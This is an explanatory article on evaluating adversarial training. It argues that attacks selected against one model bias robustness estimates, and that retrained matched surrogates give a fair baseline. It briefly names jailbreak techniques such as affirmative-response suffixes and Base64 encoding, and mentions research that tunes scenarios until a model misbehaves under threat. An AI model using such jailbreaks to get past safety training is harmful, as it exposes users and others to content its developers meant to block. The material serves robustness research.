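# Retrained surrogate models as a fair baseline for measuring adversarial training

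## Adversarial training and how its benefit is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, train it on those inputs, and then attack it again to see whether it fails less often. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. Developers now apply the method to language models too, for instance to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a chatbot. They measure the benefit by comparing the *original model*, which has no defence and on which they first found their attacks, with the *defended model*, which went through adversarial training. The measured benefit depends a good deal on where the attacks came from.

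### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output; Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term in this broad sense. The standard illustration is an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph and so changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture: a panda, which the network now labels "gibbon". The pattern comes from the network's own gradients:

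$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network with parameters $\theta$ is about the image $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and the attack moves each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. $\varepsilon$ is limited because a large enough change would turn the panda into a picture of something else.

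With language models, the corresponding attack is a jailbreak. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with vandalism, and an attacker rewords the request so that the model answers it. *Jailbroken* (2023) describes an attacker who wants an on-topic answer to a prompt P and submits a modified prompt P′ to get it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions crude modifications such as adding a suffix that tells the model to open its answer with "Sure, here's", or writing the request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. There is usually no $\varepsilon$ limiting the difference between the prompts, so P′ may look nothing like P as long as the answer serves the original request.

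### Training against attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make, and $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}$ is the average over inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each input that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually intractable, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient-sign step several times and brings the total change back inside $\mathcal{S}$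 after each step. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, they took seven such steps on each training image and then updated the network on the altered image. They restarted the attack each time an image was reused, so it always targeted the current network.

The attack method used in training limits the conclusions that the result can support. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method and a large $\varepsilon$, it overfitted to the narrow set of examples that this method produces and had no robustness against the multi-step attack.

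Many developers of text models use a simpler method, in which they collect attacks, add them to the training data and train again. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, call this adversarial data augmentation. Their program takes sentences that a classifier labels correctly, swaps words for synonyms until the classifier mislabels them, and adds the altered sentences to the original training set with their correct labels. The number of possible synonym combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so any collection covers a small part of what an attacker could try.

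People can also collect adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote injurious continuations that the classifier labelled harmless. Over three rounds, the team added 1,492 passages from this manual work, 12,514 machine paraphrases and 4,904 passages that contractors had rewritten with the help of a tool. Each time, they removed an equal number of ordinary passages, which kept every training set at 166,210 items so that any improvement could not be due to having more data.

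### Success rates, transfer and training runs

The usual yardstick is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks in a set that make a given model fail. For a model $f$ and an *attack set* $A$ of $n$ attacks,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f, A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a\in A} J(f(a), a)$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if not. Papers on classifiers often report the complement, accuracy under attack. Judging is trivial there, since the correct label is known. For a chatbot the judge may be a person, a search for stock phrases of refusal or a second language model, and its mistakes pass straight into the rate. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used an automatic judge by whose labels their models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts 52.8% of the time on average. An audit of the labels brought the figure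 down to 27.8%.

Two attack success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of clinical trials, where no one would compare three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Similarly, a rate that counts an attack as successful if any of several sampled answers is harmful is not comparable to a rate based on one answer per attack. Confidence intervals do not fix this mismatch, because they reflect only the precision of each estimate, and the two rates estimate different quantities.

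An attack's *attack source* is the model on which the attacker generated it, and *transfer* is the attack's success on any other model. Mądry and colleagues measured how much the source matters by attacking one defended CIFAR10 network with seven-step attacks generated on three different models. Without any attack, the network classified 87.3% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.0% under attacks generated on the network itself, to 64.2% under attacks from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% under attacks from an undefended copy trained only on natural images. A reader who saw only the last figure would think the network close to invulnerable.

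An independently trained copy of a model is a different target because chance enters a *training run*, one complete execution of a training recipe, at several points. The *random seed* is a number that fixes the software's random choices, typically the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Some variation remains even with a fixed seed, because parallel computations on graphics processors do not always give bit-identical results. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed, the second model broke on noticeably different prompts from the first. Two runs of one recipe therefore give two models, which often have nearly equal accuracy on ordinary data but make different errors on individual items.

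### Static and targeted evaluation

Si and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing a defence. Earlier researchers often didn't say which one they had used, and Si and colleagues had to email some of them to find out.

| | Static evaluation | Targeted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An attack source (usually the original model), an attack method, the models to test | An attack method, the models to test |
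| Procedure | Generate attacks on the source once, keep those that succeed, put the same set to every model | Generate new attacks against each model in turn |
| Output | One attack set, with a success rate for each model on it | A separate attack set and success rate for each model |

In targeted evaluation, the second procedure, the target is the model. The name is easy to confuse with "targeted attack", which in work on image classifiers means an attack that aims at a particular wrong label, such as "gibbon". Targeted evaluation does not require attacks to aim at a particular label.

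In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and redesigns the method to get around it, whereas targeted evaluation may only run an existing method again. Carlini and colleagues give the example of gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients that standard attacks follow. Those attacks then fail even when run afresh on the defended model, but the damaging inputs still exist, and an attacker who knows about the masking can find them another way. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

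According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), developers of language-model defences still typically test them on fixed sets of attack strings or with weak automatic methods. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites repeated cases in which a defence looked robust on a fixed set and then failed when an attacker optimised against it.

One reason for the habit is that new attacks take time and money. Contractors in the study by Ziegler and colleagues needed 20 minutes on average to find one attack on the undefended classifier, and 44 minutes after adversarial training. With a tool that suggested word changes, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. At 26 minutes each, a thousand new attacks on a single defended model would take more than 430 hours, not counting the time other contractors would need to check that every passage really contains an injury. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts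 and colleagues (2020) paid people to write reading-comprehension questions that a model answers wrongly. The 36,000 questions, split equally among three models, cost about 27,000 dollars including training and checking, or 9,000 dollars per model. Automatic attacks are cheaper, but Si and colleagues still found it too slow to attack all 25,000 film reviews in one of their test sets and attacked only 488.

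A fixed set of attacks also makes models easier to compare, because every model is tested on the same items. Chang and colleagues gave 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections to 150 models, with 20 answers per prompt, and could then compare any two models prompt by prompt. Paying people to write new jailbreaks for each model would not have been feasible. When attacks are written fresh, a skilled attacker can make a robust model look weak, so Ziegler and colleagues assigned contractors to classifiers at random each day without telling them which one they had. Their interface accepted only successful attacks, so the success rate on a model's own set would always have been 100%. They therefore compared the minutes contractors spent per successful attack. That time doubled after adversarial training, which is evidence for the defence that does not depend on replaying old attacks.

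### Two kinds of surrogate

The word *surrogate*, or *substitute* in some papers, has two meanings in this field. In security research it usually means a stand-in for a model that an attacker cannot inspect. The attacker builds attacks on the surrogate and relies on them transferring to the real model. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) distinguishes a one-surrogate attack from a multi-surrogate attack, in which the attacker looks for inputs that fool several surrogates at once and can test them on further surrogates before using them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used surrogates trained with other random seeds, and attacks built on even one of them still worked on the detector, though less often.

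In the other sense, a surrogate is a model that an evaluator attacks in place of the original. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three models ten times on the same data, with new initial weights and a new order of examples, and tested the retrained models on the questions that people had written to defeat the originals. They used the resulting scores as a baseline for later comparisons, because retraining alone can produce that much improvement. A *matched surrogate* is a surrogate of this kind, retrained with the original's recipe and hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) but with a new seed and without the defence.

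An attacker's surrogate can have any architecture, as long as its attacks transfer, but a matched surrogate has to share the original's recipe. Otherwise, the comparison would measure other differences as well as the defence. The same network could still serve as both kinds of surrogate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 image classifiers with the same architecture and data, then used two as attack sources and the other 100 as targets.

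Static evaluation does not show how much of a measured gain adversarial training caused, so the evaluator needs a surrogate. Suppose an attack set defeats the original model every time and the defended model 40 times in 100, a measured gain of 60 percentage points. The original model does so badly because the developers kept only attacks that beat it (the *selection effect*). The defended model usually also comes from a different training run, so some of the 60 points might have appeared even if the developers had retrained the model without the defence.

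## Why attacks found on one model make other models look robust

If developers try candidate attacks on the original model and keep only those that succeed, that model's attack success rate on the resulting set is 100%, however robust it is. Any other model's rate can only be the same or lower. How much lower a matched surrogate's rate would be depends on how consistently the attacks work from one training run to the next.

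### The success rate on a fresh training run

Suppose someone repeated the undefended training recipe many times with new seeds. Let $p_i$ be the share of the resulting models that attack $i$ breaks, which is also the probability that it breaks a model from one random run. The original model came from one such run, so developers who try attack $i$ on it will keep the attack with probability $p_i$. From a large pool of attacks, they keep a share $\mathbb{E}[p]$, the average of $p_i$ over the pool.

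Now they train a matched surrogate. Its seed has nothing to do with the original's, so candidate $i$ breaks both models with probability $p_i^2$, and a share $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ of the pool breaks both. Dividing by the share that broke the original gives the expected success rate of the kept attacks on the surrogate:

$$U=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\mathbb{E}[p]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

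The term $\mathbb{E}[p]$ is the rate that the whole pool would have had without any selection. The variance term raises it, because an attack that works on most runs is more likely to survive the test on the original than one that works on few. The kept attacks really are stronger than the average candidate, only less so than their perfect record on the original suggests. The difference is the selection effect:

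$$1-U=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. Pupils with the top marks in one exam tend to do a little worse in the next, because some of them were lucky with the questions. Here, the original model's poor result is partly due to chance, because the attacks were selected for succeeding against it. A model that was not used in the selection performs at its normal level.

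If the defended model has an attack success rate of $D$ on the same set, the naive gain splits into two parts:

$$1-D=(1-U)+(U-D)$$

Only $U-D$ is due to the defence. An evaluator who has tested only the original and defended models knows the sum but can't work out $U-D$ from it.

### An example with two kinds of attack

Take 1,000 candidates, half of which break 90% of undefended runs and half 10%.

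| Candidates | Number tried | Expected to beat the original, and kept | Of those, expected to beat a matched surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.9$ | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| $p=0.1$ | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 410 |

The surrogate fails on 410 of the 500 kept attacks, a rate of 0.82, although it has no defence. If the defended model's rate is 0.60, that is 0.40 lower than the original model's rate of 1.00. Retraining accounts for 0.18 of this drop and the defence for 0.22, so comparing the defended model only with the original makes the defence look nearly twice as effective as it is. Even a defence with no effect would appear to lower the rate by 18 percentage points.

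The size of the error depends on how much $p$ varies. In each pool below, the average candidate has a 0.5 chance of breaking the original, and the defended model's rate on the kept attacks is again 0.60.

| Pool | Rate on a matched surrogate | Selection effect | Effect of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half $p=1$, half $p=0$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Half $p=0.9$, half $p=0.1$ | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
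| All $p=0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

When every $p$ is 0 or 1, there is no bias, because each attack breaks either every undefended model or none, so the original is as good a baseline as any other run. An attack that breaks them all might exploit a gap in the training data that every run shares, such as a language in which the model never saw a refusal.

The bias is largest when every attack has the same $p$, so that beating one model is no sign that an attack will beat another. The variance is then zero, and the surrogate's rate falls to $\mathbb{E}[p]$. In the last row of the table, the naive comparison shows a gain of 40 points even though the defence has done harm. The bias is also larger when successes are rare. If every candidate breaks only one run in twenty, developers who try enough candidates can still fill an attack set, and a matched surrogate will resist 95% of it.

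An evaluator who has only the original and the defended model cannot tell the three pools apart. In each, half of the candidates beat the original and 60% of the kept ones beat the defended model. More attacks of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 0.60 but would not show which row applies. The evaluator could find that out by training another undefended model.

The formula assumes that developers write the candidates before trying them. Many attackers instead adjust each attempt to the original model's responses, either by following its gradients or by rewording a prompt until it works. An attack can then succeed on the original even if its $p$ is low, and the set fills up with attacks that fit that model in particular. If this process made every candidate in the two-kind example succeed on the original, the surrogate's rate would fall from 0.82 to 0.50. *Evaluating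 the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that malware samples optimised against one training run, with ten bytes changed, evaded that model 90% of the time but evaded a model trained with another seed only 35% of the time. If the second model had included a defence, someone could easily have credited the defence with the 55-point difference.

### Lucky responses

A chatbot usually samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Developers may keep an attack because of a single lucky response. They can measure this effect, which is unrelated to training, by running the kept attacks on the original model again.

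Let $q_{ir}$ be the probability that one response from run $r$ to attack $i$ is harmful, so that $p_i$ is the average of $q_{ir}$ over runs. Suppose developers keep an attack after one harmful response from the original. If they then sample one new response per kept attack from the same model, the expected success rate is

$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}$$

where the average is over both attacks and runs. The selection effect $1-U$ now has two components. The drop from 1 to $R$ comes from lucky responses, and the drop from $R$ to $U$ comes from the training run:

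$$R-U=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{ir})\big]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

The numerator is the variance of an attack's success probability from run to run, averaged over attacks. Suppose that each strong attack in the earlier example always works on 80% of runs and works half the time on the other 20%, for an average of 0.9. Each weak attack never works on 80% of runs and works half the time on the rest, for an average of 0.1. Of the 500 attacks that developers keep, 400 always work on the original and 100 work half the time. New responses from the original are therefore harmful in 450 of 500 cases, a rate of 0.90. The surrogate's rate is still 0.82.

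An evaluator who resamples the original would report a gain of 0.30 for the defended model instead of 0.40. That is closer to the true 0.22, but 0.08 of it would appear in any retrained model. Resampling fully corrects for selection only if all runs respond to each attack with the same probabilities. At the other extreme, a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input has an $R$ of 1, so resampling changes nothing and the whole selection effect comes from the training run.

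Chang and colleagues separated sampling luck from real differences between models by using half of a model's responses to pick the prompts that broke it most often, then scoring it on the other half. With that luck removed, a model from another pretraining run still broke about 7% less often on those prompts than the original model, while a model from the same pretraining run broke 0.6% less often.

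Lucky responses matter more if developers try each attack many times and keep it if any try succeeds. An attack that works with probability $q$ on each try is kept after $k$ tries with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. A prompt that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of being kept after 100 tries, but will then fail 98% of the time on the same model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 responses to each of a set of undisguised harmful requests. The attack success rate was 100% when they searched the responses for keywords and 50% when a language model judged them. A developer who collected attacks this way could fill a set with plain requests.

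*Propensity Inference* (2026), which studies when language models misbehave, calls this kind of reasoning circular analysis. Experimenters adjust a test scenario until the model misbehaves, then remove one feature, such as a threat to the model, and compare the two versions. Misbehaviour would tend to drop even if the threat were irrelevant, because the experimenters tuned only the first version. The paper accepts such tuning when the aim is to show that a safeguard can fail. Its own comparisons tested each change on randomly chosen scenarios and models, so that no single model determined which changes were kept.

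### Test sets written against one model

The selection effect is easy to see in research on language understanding, where people have built test sets from one model's mistakes. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding from a short passage whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They paid people to write statements that a model would label wrongly. In the first round, the model was BERT-Large, which they had trained on two ordinary collections of such problems. Writers had up to five attempts and saw the model's probabilities after each one. Other people then checked the writers' labels, and the test set consists of 1,000 confirmed mistakes.

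BERT's accuracy on this set was 0.0%, which *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes as zero "by construction". Random guessing would have scored about 33%. After Nie and colleagues added the first round's training examples and retrained BERT, it scored 44.2%. They report no second BERT trained without the new examples, so their results don't show how much of the 44-point gain came from adversarial training.

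Other figures in the same study suggest that the true gain was much smaller. RoBERTa, a stronger model that had seen only the two ordinary collections, scored 47.6% on the first-round test set. It led BERT by only one to four points on ordinary test data, so most of its much larger lead here is probably because nobody had selected these statements against it. Writers aimed the later rounds of the test at RoBERTa instead of BERT. Training on the first-round examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28.9% to 32.6% on the second round and from 28.8% to 29.3% on the third. These small gains are not measured from an artificial zero, but they may understate the benefit, since the later rounds are harder and less like the examples BERT had trained on.

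For those later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models with different seeds and picked one at random for each writer's attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. RoBERTa's accuracy was 19.3% on the second round and 20.4% on the third. Nie and colleagues note that this is well below chance and infer that writers had found weaknesses of the model class in general. There could still be a sizeable selection effect, because roughly 80% of the attacks worked, compared with 100% for a single model on its own mistakes, and the 80% includes attacks that had targeted the tested models themselves.

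Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same ordinary data, which makes it possible to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the adversarial questions. On the questions written to defeat it, the original RoBERTa matched the reference answer exactly 0.0% of the time. RoBERTa retrained on the ordinary data averaged 16.1%, and RoBERTa trained on the adversarial questions as well averaged 34.7%. Nearly half of the apparent gain therefore came from retraining alone. For BiDAF, an older and weaker model, the averages were 11.6% without the adversarial questions and 14.4% with them. Adding 10,000 adversarial questions therefore raised BiDAF's score by 2.8 points, but the naive comparison with the original model would have shown a gain of 14.4.

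### Eighteen models as filters

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered existing test sets, repeating the process with 18 different models, because having people write new questions against many models would be expensive. They used four datasets, two of natural language inference and two of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

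Their filter, AFLite, removes the items that are easy for a given model. It uses a copy of the model with some training on the task to turn each item into a list of numbers, then trains 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the training data, represented by these lists. If at least 75% of them label a test item correctly, the algorithm discards the item. It repeats this on the remaining items until a round removes too few training examples to continue. The surviving items are hard for the filtering model, much as an attack set is hard for the original model.

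Phang and colleagues tested all 18 models on every filtered set and ranked them by accuracy. They then compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the set it had filtered. No model rose, and almost every model fell, typically by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall.

The models under test were fine-tuned on the task in separate runs and shared only the pretrained model with the copy used for filtering. Part of the selection effect evidently depends on the pretrained model, and new fine-tuning does not remove it. If a defended model starts from a different pretrained model than the original, it will look more robust for that reason too, and comparing it with a surrogate that repeats only the original's fine-tuning will not show how much.

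Phang and colleagues discuss a weakness in the rankings. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, one of the inference datasets, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered by the strongest model, where guessing would give about 33%. With 18 models in so narrow a range, a few more right or wrong answers can change the order. This helps explain why rankings also changed when a model had no part in the filtering. It explains the self-filtering result poorly, because random changes in order should have moved some of the models in the middle of the table up.

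Filtering also favoured items with doubtful labels. Average agreement among the five people who labelled each MNLI item was 88.5% on the full set and 73.2% on the version filtered by the strongest model. Attack sets collected by hand have the same problem. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary test passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. If a label is plainly wrong, every competent model "fails" on the item, so its $p$ in the formula is close to 1. Such items reduce the selection effect, but only by making the attack set a worse test of robustness.

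Phang and colleagues also trained their models on ordinary data only and tested them on the two hand-written collections, the inference test by Nie and colleagues and the reading-comprehension questions by Bartolo and colleagues. On the first round of the inference test, about half of the models performed at chance and the stronger ones clearly above it. On the second and third rounds, most were at chance, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, against which people had written those rounds, was markedly below chance. This was a new RoBERTa-Large, trained on less data than the models the writers had faced, so many of the attacks still worked after a change of both seed and training data. On the reading-comprehension questions, all models did worse when the questions had been written against a stronger model, and there were signs that the targeted model was affected more than the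 rest.

They say they cannot draw strong conclusions about hand-written test sets, because only two of the models that the examples were written against, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 they evaluated. Neither was one of the strong models that distorted the rankings most when used for filtering. They advise evaluating a wide range of models and not measuring a test set's difficulty with a model used to create it, which in an evaluation of adversarial training includes the original model.

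### Four classifiers and a missing baseline

Ziegler and colleagues nearly ran the right comparison. They had four versions of their injury classifier. One was a baseline without adversarial training, and the other three had training data that included the attacks from the first round, the first two rounds or all three. Contractors attacked each classifier with the tool that suggested word changes, and Ziegler and colleagues tested every classifier on all four resulting sets of attacks. They report the false negative rate, which is the share of injurious passages that a classifier lets through and, here, the attack success rate.

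A classifier's rate on its own set is 1.0 because the tool accepted only successful attacks. The tool also encouraged attacks that fitted one classifier closely, because it sorted its word suggestions by how much each would lower that classifier's score. In one published log, the writer starts with a passage about a building containing more than a hundred bodies, and the classifier gives the passage an injury score of 0.67. Over 23 minutes of editing, the score drops to 0.066, rises to 0.11 and finally reaches 0.002, just below that classifier's threshold of about 0.0021. A retrained copy would have caught the passage if it had scored it only slightly higher.

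Ziegler and colleagues tell readers to ignore the four rates of 1.0. Among the other twelve, later classifiers generally let fewer attacks through, and the last one was robust to the attacks written against its predecessors. Attacks written against the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, even though selection favoured the earlier classifiers, since nobody had chosen those attacks to beat them. Ziegler and colleagues reasonably conclude that adversarial training had mostly left old weaknesses in place and had not created new ones.

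On the attacks written against the baseline, setting aside the 1.0s leaves no undefended model for comparison, because the other three classifiers all had adversarial training. The attacks written against the two intermediate classifiers are more useful, because they targeted neither the baseline nor the last classifier. The last classifier did better than the baseline on these attacks, which points to a real benefit. But there is only one classifier for each kind of training, so some of the difference could come from chance differences between the two training runs. The doubling in the time that contractors needed per attack has the same limitation. Using fresh attacks avoids the selection effect, but it does not average over training runs.

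Ziegler and colleagues had retrained the baseline many times. For each of the four conditions, they trained 25 models, using five seeds at each of five learning rates, and kept the one with the lowest false negative rate on data held out for this choice. Four of the 24 rejected baselines had the same learning rate as the chosen one and differed from it only in the seed. These four may have been slightly weaker, since they did worse on the held-out data, but otherwise they were matched surrogates, and training each had already taken 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Ziegler and colleagues report no results for them on the attacks written against the chosen baseline.

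## How much an attack's success depends on the training run

Ziegler and colleagues could have used their four spare baselines to measure how many of their attacks depended on a single training run. Other researchers have trained many models with the same recipe and tried the same attacks on all of them. In some of these experiments, nearly every attack still works on a retrained model, and in others most fail. The outcome depends on how the attacker made the attacks and, for language models, on how much of the training the researchers repeated.

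### Image classifiers with different initial weights

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici trained 101 copies of VGG-19, a standard image network, on the CIFAR10 photographs, changing only the random initial weights. They then used one copy to make 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 test images. All 10,000 fooled that copy, but on average each fooled only 36% of the other 100 copies. If that copy had been the original model in an evaluation, a matched surrogate would have resisted an average of 64% of the attack set without any defence.

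With smaller networks and handwritten digits, only 8% of the attacks transferred to the retrained networks. The same attacks worked 74% of the time on random forests, which are classifiers built from many decision trees. An evaluator who used a random forest as the undefended baseline would have concluded that the retrained networks were well defended.

Katzir and Elovici then repeated the photograph experiment with two source networks and 100 targets. They attacked both sources using the same images and settings, then checked whether each matching pair of attacks had the same result on the targets. The results agreed 80% of the time, mostly because both attacks failed. When they excluded examples that had fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. Under a stricter count, in which the target also had to give the same wrong label as the source, the two figures were 82% and 14%. Two training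 runs of the same recipe therefore yield quite different attack sets, even with the same attack method. The average success rate may also vary, because the 80% and 27% figures are possible only if at most about 27% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 36% in the single-source experiment.

The low transfer is partly due to the attack method, HopSkipJump. It moves along the network's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels, and ends very close to it. The attack then fails on another network if that network's boundary is slightly further from the original image. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compared networks with the same architecture, training process and accuracy but different initial weights. The direction from the original image to the adversarial examples differed between networks, even with the same attack method.

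Attacks that go well past the border transfer much better. Mądry and colleagues' multi-step attack raises the loss as far as the limit $\varepsilon$ allows. They trained undefended CIFAR10 networks of two sizes and attacked each with examples generated on an independently trained copy. Accuracy fell to 6.6% for the smaller network and 0.0% for the larger one. Attacks generated on the networks themselves reduced accuracy to 1.2% and 4.1%, so the copy's attacks were about as damaging. When attacks transfer this well, the selection effect is close to zero, and the original model is nearly as good a baseline as a matched surrogate.

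The source of an attack matters more for defended networks. After adversarial training, the larger network of Mądry and colleagues withstood multi-step attacks generated on a defended copy better than those generated on the network itself. The gap was wider with a second attack, which maximises a different measure of error. Accuracy was 46.8% when that attack was generated on the network itself and 78.7% when it was generated on the copy. In a related experiment on handwritten digits, they found that the gradients of two copies were less alike after adversarial training than after ordinary training, so an attacker who follows one copy's gradients is less likely to damage the other. Developers who train in several rounds collect attacks against a partly defended model from the second round on, and those attacks may be more specific to one run than the first round's were.

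### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train language models in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In *post-training*, developers train the resulting *base model* on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Both phases involve chance, and an evaluator who repeats only post-training keeps the chance effects of the original pretraining run.

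Chang and colleagues designed their study of 150 models to measure the two separately. They began with DataDecide, a public collection of base models with one billion parameters. Its developers had prepared 25 data recipes, each a corpus with its own sources and filtering, and pretrained three models on each recipe with different seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, changing only the order of the examples. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where they learned to imitate example answers, including refusals. They then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), where they learned to favour the better of two answers.

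For each model and jailbreak prompt, they calculated the share of the 20 answers that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, even if one model is more vulnerable overall.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even a model tested twice would not correlate perfectly with itself. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

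$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the measured correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho_a$ is the reliability of model $a$, which is the expected correlation between two sets of 20 answers from that model. Reliability was estimated by correlating rates from the odd-numbered answers with rates from the even-numbered ones. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability for the full 20 answers is $2h/(1+h)$.

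To check the method, researchers repeated the post-training of twelve models from the same base model with the same seed, changing only how they spread the work over the processors. The measured correlation between the old and new versions was 0.945. Correcting for sampling noise raised it to 0.9999, so that noise accounts for nearly all of the apparent disagreement.

### Agreement among the 150 models

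The comparison gave the following averages over the 25 data recipes. The second column of figures is the second model's break rate divided by the first model's, for the tenth of prompts that broke the first model most often. The third is the share of prompts that break the second model at least nine times in ten, among those that break the first model that often.

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | Success ratio on the most effective tenth | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
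|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order of the three rows is the same for every data recipe. The corrected correlation was at least 0.966 for every pair of models that shared a base model and at most 0.857 for every pair that shared only a recipe. Unusual data can have a larger effect. One recipe kept only the top 3% of documents by a quality filter, and its models correlated with those of other recipes at 0.647.

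The last column exaggerates the effect of a new post-training seed. Many prompts lie near the 90% threshold, and with 20 answers, chance alone can push them across it. Among models with the same base model, a prompt broke one model at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% in only one case in about 240,000. Among models from separate pretraining runs, this happened in about two cases per thousand.

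The automatic judge might have inflated the difference, since models with the same base model write similar answers and could lead it to make the same mistakes. To check, two of the authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With these labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher between models with the same base model, without the noise correction. The 95% interval, from 0.036 to 0.294, is wide but excludes zero. The judge's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in the fine-tuning data with different ones, and the difference barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178.

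Any two models will agree to some extent, because nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the most effectively disguised ones. Chang and colleagues removed this shared element using a part of the prompt collection in which each prompt wraps one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 reusable jailbreak templates. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The remaining correlation was 0.946 between models with the same base model and 0.421 between models from separate pretraining runs. Models from separate runs therefore agree fairly well on which templates and requests are dangerous in general, but much less on which combinations of the two work, and an attack set is a list of such combinations.

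### From disagreement to bias

The ratios in the table come from prompts that nearly always worked on the original model. Developers who keep an attack after a single harmful answer collect many attacks that are less reliable. Putting the study's figures into the earlier formulas for $R$ and $U$ gives a rough estimate for that case. $R$ is the kept attacks' success rate on new answers from the original model, and $U$ is their success rate on a matched surrogate.

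In the twelve models of one data recipe, the average non-refusal rate was 0.49. The variance of the rates across prompts was about 0.12, or 0.115 after subtracting sampling noise. If all the models have the same average and variance, the corrected correlation gives the share of this variance that two models have in common:

$$R\approx 0.49+\frac{0.115}{0.49}\approx 0.73,\qquad U\approx 0.49+\frac{0.81\times 0.115}{0.49}\approx 0.68$$

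This value of $U$ assumes a surrogate from a new pretraining run. If the surrogate repeats only post-training, the factor 0.81 becomes 0.98 and $U$ is about 0.72. The original fails on every kept attack at the time of selection, so most of the selection effect here, about 27 points, comes from lucky answers. A new pretraining run adds four to five points, and a new post-training seed adds less than half a point.

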